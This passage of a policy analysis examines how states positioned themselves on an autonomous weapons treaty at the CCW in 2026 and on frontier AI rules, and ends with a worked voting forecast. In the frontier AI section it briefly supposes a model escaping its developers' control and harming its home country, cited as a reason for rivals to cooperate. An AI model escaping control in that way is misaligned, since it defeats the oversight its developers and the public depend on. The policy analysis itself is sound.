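These choices make 130 a generous estimate of support. The list of opponents is probably more reliable, because a campaign that wants a treaty to look inevitable has little reason to add states whose opposition is doubtful. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, as saying that only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument. Her count agrees with the monitor's list but leaves out the fifty or so states that have taken no position.

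### The 26 states that spoke most

Automated Decision Research also counted speeches at the expert group's session in March 2026. Forty-nine countries spoke, and 26 of them did so at least five times. Russia spoke most often, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. Of those 26 countries, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

The split among the most active speakers was much closer than 130 to 12, because they included two-thirds of all opponents and a tenth of supporters. Opponents evidently thought the drafting was worth their diplomats' time, while most supporters left it to others.

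The monitor's list gives 25 of the 26 names. Eight of these states are on its list of opponents: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All eight are among the fifteen largest military spenders, along with only two of the other named states, France and Italy. If spending were unrelated to opposition, the chance that all eight opponents would be among those ten big spenders would be about 4 in 100,000.

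The 2025 committee vote committed states to less than a binding instrument would. For the same 25 states, the table shows how many errors four simple forecasts would have made in predicting which states did not vote yes and which oppose a binding instrument.

| States predicted to withhold support | Errors, 2025 committee vote | Errors, binding instrument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 |
| The ten large military spenders | 8 | 2 |
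| The nine outside the cluster munitions treaty | 5 | 7 |
| The five large spenders outside that treaty | 3 | 3 |

Military spending was the worst predictor of the vote and the best predictor of opposition to a treaty. The record of restraint improved the forecast of the vote only when combined with spending. Adding it to the forecast of treaty opposition made that forecast slightly less accurate, because it wrongly predicted that Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom would not oppose a treaty.

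This is good evidence that capability matters more as commitments demand more of states. The evidence that values determine votes that demand little is weaker, since membership of the cluster munitions treaty measures conduct rather than declared values, and prediction improved by only one error out of 25. The pattern may also be sharper here than among all governments, because states that speak often are likely to hold firm views.

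The spending rule does not explain France's change of position. The campaign listed France among the firm opponents of a treaty in 2020. By 2023, according to *The Political Landscape*, it was ready to negotiate measures without first deciding what kind of instrument would contain them. Its military industry had not shrunk. But France had left the legal form open, so it had not yet accepted the harder commitment, a legally binding treaty.

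### The November 2026 review conference

The review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November had to decide whether the CCW would negotiate a treaty. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the first proposal, from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. He wrote it as incoming chair of the committee responsible, so it was an attempt at a compromise and is weak evidence of Peru's own preferences.

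The United States wanted voluntary norms. According to JURIST, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Israel had earlier cited the "operational advantages" of autonomous weapons.

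The three largest military spenders in western Europe started from different positions. Britain was on the monitor's list of opponents, and France had said it was willing to negotiate but had not settled the form. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, from a government that has since left office, rejected weapons that operate entirely without human control and called for an international ban on them. That wording is compatible with Schialer's proposal, but also with a narrow ban that would leave most German weapons programmes untouched.

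Russia began by blocking the agenda over the role of the European Union, which attends CCW meetings as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that Russia wanted to confine observers to a slot at the end of the day, and to end that slot if any state found a statement too political. The same dispute had stalled two smaller CCW meetings the week before. At those meetings, the United States and Britain objected to Russia's terms, and Germany argued that they would undermine the conference president. So the opponents of a treaty did not act as a bloc on procedure.

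Delegates met informally all week. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, as saying that the conference ended without formally adopting its agenda or rules of procedure.

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then changed. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and some delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate". A Friday proposal used the term "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand. During the night the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

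At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

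Under the final mandate, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will then decide. This goes only slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered elements of an instrument. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A diplomat quoted by The Jerusalem Post said that the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility".

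Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published a count of 98 states under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more broadly, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The broader description may explain much of the rise from the 70 parties counted in September. It would include a government like France's, which had agreed to talks but not to a treaty.

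### How consensus multiplies the weight of a few states

If all 98 states were CCW parties, they made up 77 per cent of the membership, twelve more than a two-thirds majority requires. But the CCW decides by consensus, so they could not get the word "negotiate" into the text.

Every party has the same formal right to block, but few are in a position to use it. A small state that held up 127 others would face pressure from all of them, and they might go ahead without it, because its absence would weaken a treaty very little. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States would leave out some of the most important weapons. The majority therefore had more reason to keep making concessions to those two governments than it would have had with Burundi. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration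 into a requirement, which gives any state that withholds agreement "disproportionate leverage".

Consensus also hides opponents. Løvold's account of the last night attributes the deletions to Russia and the United States and does not mention Australia, Britain, India, Japan or South Korea. Those governments may have been ready to compromise, or they may have had no need to object because others were already doing so. The outcome would be the same either way, so we cannot tell from it how far Britain would go if it held the only remaining veto.

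Capability better explains which states could block than which states did. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the reluctant governments as those that have the technology, including the United States and Russia. China also has the technology and spends twice as much on its armed forces as Russia, but Russia was the state still refusing at two in the morning, and it had held up the agenda over a matter unrelated to the weapons. Russia's willingness to stand alone mattered as well as its arsenal, which lends some support to Nadibaidze's account of Russia as a great power that insists on equal treatment.

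### Whether supporters have paid anything

Governments that support a treaty they expect to fail give up nothing either. If Russia was certain to refuse, *p* was close to zero, and a government could gain goodwill from campaigners and voters without risking its weapons. On this view, the support of the 98 states is no better evidence of their values than the 163 yes votes in New York.

If the objection were literally true, though, more states would have declared support. Australia, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea could also have declared for a treaty and left the veto to Russia. They voted yes on the 2025 resolution but did not declare for a treaty, so they probably saw some risk in doing so, such as having the declaration quoted back at them in later talks or making a treaty more likely. Pressure from Washington is another possible reason, since an American ally might lose at least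 as much goodwill as it gained by declaring support.

The objection is stronger against the supporters, because they could have avoided the veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes the procedure in Article 8 of the convention. Any party or group of parties can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, at least 65 of the 128 parties, the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference, which states outside the CCW can attend. By September 2026 the campaign counted 70 parties ready to negotiate, but in November they accepted the weaker mandate.

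That choice could mean that some of the 70 supported negotiations in principle but were less keen once they became a real prospect. It could also reflect a reasonable judgement about what a treaty is for. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so one drafted over Russian and American objections would not restrain Russian or American weapons. Many governments had endorsed negotiations within the CCW because the major military powers belong to it. The November record does not favour either explanation.

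Support for a treaty is most informative when it comes from states with something to lose. Stop Killer Robots notes that some backers of the working paper Brazil submitted on behalf of 44 states in November 2025 have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. A treaty would require a real sacrifice from these governments, although declaring an interest is very different from owning the weapons.

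A treaty process outside the CCW would be a harder test of states' support. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and other countries to prepare one before the conference opened, on the model of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Rauf thinks whether this happens depends on whether the next two years of talks produce anything and, if they don't, whether the majority has the will to act. Governments that attended would have to defy Washington and Moscow before any treaty existed, and those with weapons covered by the text would then have to give them up. If capability decides which states accept such sacrifices, capable supporters such as Pakistan should hesitate first, and Austria and most African states last. If Pakistan signed while India stayed away, its support for a ban would be much harder to dismiss as a position that required no sacrifice.

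## Forecasting coalitions on frontier AI rules

Frontier AI rules are limits or duties that governments place on the developers of the most capable AI models. For example, a government might require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or forbid it to train a model beyond a certain scale until it can show that people will stay in control. The European Union already imposes duties of this kind, but no worldwide treaty does anything similar. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer must then assess the dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

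In the weapons talks, capability predicted which states would oppose a demanding treaty, while votes on mild resolutions often depended on the wording of the text or the outlook of the government in office. Frontier AI has no negotiating record as long as the one from Geneva. The evidence comes from summit declarations, one regional treaty and a few UN votes, and governments gave up very little by agreeing to most of these.

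### Three summit declarations

In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States but not Russia. The participants acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Among the possible causes they listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might do something its developers didn't want. They promised joint research and risk-based policies, but left each country to decide its own policies.

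In Paris in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation, the German broadcaster DW reported (2025). A British spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. A list of signatures puts the two governments in the same group, even though the reasons they gave were different.

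The February 2026 summit in New Delhi produced the longest list. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations when the declaration came out. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names, 90 of them countries, including Britain, China, Israel, Russia and the United States.

These governments agreed to very little. The New Delhi text never uses "risk" or "safety", uses "voluntary" ten times, and commends "industry-led voluntary measures" in its security passage. All but two of the countries represented at Bletchley endorsed this text, which is weaker than the one from 2023.

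States that voted against the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, or abstained, were more likely than others to join the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. The table groups the 184 states by how they voted on the resolution.

| Declaration | Joined, of the 166 that voted yes on weapons | Joined, of the 18 that voted no or abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 22 (13%) | 6 (33%) |
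| New Delhi, 2026 | 77 (46%) | 13 (72%) |

A gap as wide as the one for New Delhi would occur by chance about one time in thirty. The most likely reason for it is country size. Hosts want large countries at their summits, large countries have officials who work on AI, and all fifteen of the largest military spenders endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Ten of the twelve governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons also endorsed it, all except Belarus and North Korea.

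The absences of Argentina, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa and Türkiye from the New Delhi list are harder to interpret. Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, so it is unlikely to oppose a mild text on AI. It may have stayed away because India was the host. Nigeria and Türkiye had both taken part in the Bletchley summit.

### A binding treaty and the military summits

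The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Israel, Norway, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. Four of these signatories, Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, are among the twelve opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons, so these governments do not oppose all binding rules on AI.

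The convention requires little of its parties, however. They must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but the convention does not cover national defence, and they need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Each party can also choose how to deal with private companies, which rules on frontier models would affect first. The United States signed in the last months of the Biden administration, so its signature does not show the present administration's view.

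Governments have been more cautious at the summits on responsible military AI. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the "blueprint for action" and China did not. Neither country signed the declaration in Spain in February 2026, but both endorsed the New Delhi text later that month. Both documents were voluntary, so the two countries probably declined to sign the Spanish declaration because of its military subject.

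### Two votes on AI governance at the United Nations

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to write an annual report on the opportunities and risks of AI. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the idea to a recommendation by the Secretary-General's advisory body. The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all UN members can discuss rules without negotiating them.

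When the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States made the unusual request for a recorded vote on a list of scientists and lost 117 to 2. According to the United Nations, only Paraguay also voted no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, so no NATO ally voted with the United States. Newsday describes a strong American objection, but nine days later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It seems to have objected more to the UN's role in AI than to international statements about AI.

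The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries, supported the panel. In the Group of 77 (2026) statement, Uruguay welcomed the list of panel members on the bloc's behalf. But only 121 states voted, so many of the bloc's members cannot have taken part. The common statement was a poor guide to what each member did, as with the Non-Aligned Movement on weapons.

The next vote was much closer. In November 2026 Russia presented a draft resolution on AI governance in the Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December.

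Russia's draft concerned only civilian uses of AI. It affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together and addressed support for the scientific panel and the global dialogue. Kommersant lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. Russia and its co-sponsors were asking the Assembly to do more about AI, but of the five, only Burkina Faso had voted for the Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons.

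Supporters of autonomous weapons rules divided over Russia's draft on AI governance. Mexico and Ireland were among the seven countries that had just proposed treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, but Mexico voted for the draft and Ireland spoke against it on behalf of the European Union. The EU's 27 members presumably cast almost half of the 57 votes against it. Canada also objected, on behalf of itself, Australia and New Zealand. Less than four weeks earlier, 163 states had supported the First Committee's resolution on autonomous weapons. At least 87 of them did not back the AI draft, because it received only 79 votes and three of those came from Belarus, North Korea and Russia, which had voted against the weapons resolution.

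Most of the objections EconoTimes reports concerned procedure. Ireland said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada called its group's objections mainly procedural, and Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. A forecaster who read the 57 no votes as opposition to AI rules would have counted the European Union, which has the most demanding AI law in force, among the opponents.

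*Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) draws on confidential interviews with officials from all the UN's regional groups. The interviews suggest that governments' positions depend not only on the content of the rules but also on the timing, the legitimacy of the process and who would take part in any resulting agreement. Governments rarely mention these other concerns in public, which makes the debate look like a simple choice for or against a treaty.

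Paraguay is the clearest case of a state that acts differently on AI governance and on weapons. It voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons, then against the scientific panel and Russia's draft, while endorsing the New Delhi declaration. It has no large AI industry to protect, but it is the only South American country that recognises Taiwan, and it has close relations with Washington. Diplomatic alignment therefore explains its votes on AI better than capability does.

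### What may not carry over from weapons

Dozens of countries can build or buy simple autonomous weapons, while a few companies in the United States and China train the most capable AI models. Most governments have no such models, so they would give up nothing directly by accepting limits on them. If the capability argument applied unchanged to these models, nearly every state except those two would support limits.

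But governments that have no frontier models may want to use them. A poor country gains some safety when its neighbours give up a weapon, but it could lose cheap tutoring or a diagnostic service if limits on frontier models made them scarcer or more expensive. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, cites the UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven major initiatives on AI governance. Many of these states ask for a share in the technology and a say in its rules. Zambia said it abstained in November because developing countries had no secure funding to take part in the second global dialogue. Cuba voted for Russia's draft and made a similar argument.

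Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the General Debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Assembly's president said they wanted governance that is inclusive and attentive to developing countries, so that AI does not create a new divide. They did not ask for limits on AI, by this account, so counting all 128 as supporters of limits would repeat the mistake of counting every speech about humanitarian law as a vote for a weapons treaty.

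A limit on new models could also protect the companies that already have the strongest ones, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in Péczeli's account, let five states keep what everyone else gave up. India has refused to join for more than half a century because it considers the treaty discriminatory. A government that hopes its own companies will catch up could reject a cap on frontier training for the same reason, even if it had no frontier model to lose.

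Frontier AI is also mainly a civilian technology. Every government accepts that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but there is no such common starting point for rules on AI models. The officials in charge of AI rules often come from digital or trade ministries, and companies have far more at stake. Klare attributed part of the American position on military AI to the claims of technology executives, whose influence should be greater when the rules concern their main products.

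Fear of losing control of AI could instead unite rivals. Unlike a weapon that works as designed, a model that escaped its developers' control might harm the country that built it, so Washington and Beijing each have some reason to restrain their own companies as well as each other's. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. China and the United States also both accepted the passage on control at Bletchley, but neither agreement required a company to stop doing anything. The two governments would also have to agree on who writes the rules, even if they feared the same accident. According to Mills, China published a "Xiong'an Vision" in October 2026 that calls for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. In November the United States opposed a text that affirmed the UN's role.

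Inspecting AI development might expose fewer secrets than inspecting weapons does, which would weaken the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman describe. Training the largest models takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city and show up in satellite images. An inspector could in principle check how many chips ran, and for how long, without learning much about the model. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a limit based on scale could soon fail to cover the models it was meant for.

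### Whether middle powers could lead

Fortune reported that many of those who went to New Delhi hoped middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no frontier AI companies, could shape the technology together. The landmine treaty is a precedent. Canada, Norway and Austria were among the governments that led the effort for it without the largest military powers, and the cluster munitions treaty came about in much the same way.

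Optimists can also argue that middle powers have more leverage over AI than in weapons talks, because AI companies need customers in countries like Brazil and Germany, and the American and Russian armies do not. A group that included the European Union could require safety testing for any model sold to its citizens, and some companies would probably run the same tests everywhere to avoid maintaining two systems. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea supplies much of the world's high-end memory. Middle powers' rules could therefore affect American and Chinese companies even if neither government joined a treaty.

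Sceptics answer that these countries depend on the companies they would be restraining. A government whose offices and hospitals run on American models cannot easily threaten to shut them out. The countries with the most useful industries, such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, rely on American protection and would be reluctant to use those industries against American companies. Setting conditions on market access could also provoke trade retaliation. The New Delhi summit gave middle powers their best platform so far, but Fortune described it as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

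The November vote supports the sceptics on treaties, because the countries that would have to form a coalition split over a text that imposed no limits on anyone. But Russia wrote that text, and a draft from Brazil or Kenya might have divided them less. The vote also has no bearing on the conditions each government sets for its own market, which do not require a UN majority.

### A worked forecast

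Suppose that in autumn 2027 a cross-regional group, like the one that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons, asks the General Assembly to call for legally binding limits on the most capable AI models. The limits would cover civilian models, and the resolution itself would not be binding. A forecast of any one state's vote should start from the share of states that voted yes on similar texts.

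| Assembly or committee vote | Yes, share of votes cast |
|---|---|
| AI scientific panel, February 2026 | 97% |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 94% |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 93% |
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | 69% |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2025 | 68% |
| Russia's draft on AI governance, November 2026 | 43% |

The texts on nuclear weapons are probably the closest match, because they called for the most powerful states to accept limits on something they valued. A base rate of 70 per cent is therefore reasonable, which gives odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Each fact about a state then multiplies the odds, and dividing the final odds by one plus the final odds converts them to a probability.

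Voting on autonomous weapons gives a rough estimate of the effect of AI capability. In 2024, three of the seven states that the Carnegie Endowment named as reported builders of autonomous weapons voted yes and four did not, for odds of 0.75. The odds among the other voting states were 163 to 14, or 11.6, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.06. Seven states are too few to rely on, so the forecast uses a milder ratio of 0.1 for the two countries whose companies train the leading models. It uses 0.5 for countries whose large technology industries either supply the leaders or hope to catch up with them, and 1.5 for the rest.

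The other multipliers are judgements. Declared identity means what the present government has recently said or signed on AI, because the American reversal showed that old documents do not reflect a change of outlook. This factor doubles the odds for a government that favours binding or UN-led rules, halves them for one that prefers voluntary measures or light regulation, and divides them by four for one that rejects global governance of AI. Relying on Washington for protection or political support halves the odds. This figure is a compromise, because many allies abstained on nuclear command systems but few followed the American vote on autonomous weapons. A change of government also halves the odds, but only if the new government has already moved the country's votes away from UN texts of this kind.

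| State | AI capability | Declared identity | Alliance | New government | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| Kenya | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| India | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| Japan | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 37% |
| China | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 32% |
| Argentina | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 3% |

Austria's odds, for example, are 2.33 × 1.5 × 2, or 7 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. Austria gets the higher value for identity because it belongs to the European Union and is subject to the AI Act. India gets the lower one because the declaration from the summit it hosted relies on voluntary measures. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention but opposes a treaty on weapons, so its identity leaves the odds unchanged. President Milei has tried to attract AI companies by promising light regulation,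 which lowers Argentina's odds.

China's vote is the hardest to forecast, because its call for UN-centred rules suggests a yes but its AI companies give it a reason to vote no. It faced a similar conflict over autonomous weapons and abstained every time. An abstention would count in the forecast as a failure to vote yes. Abstention is also the most likely result for India and Japan.

The base rate matters more than most of the adjustments. Starting from the 2025 autonomous weapons vote would raise India's chance from 37 to 76 per cent, and starting from the vote on Russia's draft would lower it to 16 per cent. The capability multiplier for countries without an AI industry is also doubtful, since it assumes they have nothing to lose. If fear of losing access made them more reluctant than average, a multiplier of 0.5 would reduce Kenya's chance from 78 to 54 per cent.

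Multiplying also assumes that the facts are independent. In Argentina they clearly are not, because the country moved towards Washington when its government changed, so the forecast may be counting the same thing two or three times. The true figure for Argentina is probably higher than 30 per cent.

The method would have failed on Russia's draft because it gives Austria a high chance of supporting any text on AI governance, and Austria almost certainly voted no with the rest of the European Union. The forecast therefore specifies who sponsors the resolution. If Russia or China sponsored it, Austria's and Japan's probabilities of support should fall sharply and China's should rise.

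### What would count against the method

The forecast has to beat a simpler one that gives every state a 70 per cent chance of voting yes. A standard way to compare them is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each state's forecast probability and the result, with yes counted as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower is better. If Austria and Kenya voted yes and the other five states did not, the forecast would score 0.08 and the simpler one 0.38.

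The American vote should not be in doubt, so the test depends mostly on Argentina, China, India and Japan. The following comparisons assume that Austria and Kenya vote yes and the United States does not. If two of the other four voted yes, the forecast would still beat the simple rule easily. If three did, the scores would be about equal, at 0.20. If all four did, the simple rule would win, scoring 0.15 against the forecast's 0.26, and the adjustments for capability, identity and alliance would have made the forecast worse than the base rate alone.

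Seven states are a small sample, so the pattern across the whole Assembly matters too. If states without an AI industry supported the resolution less often than states with one, the capability adjustment would move forecasts in the wrong direction. That would suggest that most governments want more frontier AI, and that their record on weapons is a bad guide to their positions on frontier AI rules.

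The method would fail in a different way if China and the United States both voted yes. It treats each state's vote as independent, which puts the chance of both voting yes at about 1 per cent. But neither country is likely to accept limits unless the other does, so their votes would probably change together. A serious accident that frightened both governments could raise the chance far above 1 per cent, and forecasters could not predict that rise from the two countries' arsenals, alliances or votes on autonomous weapons.
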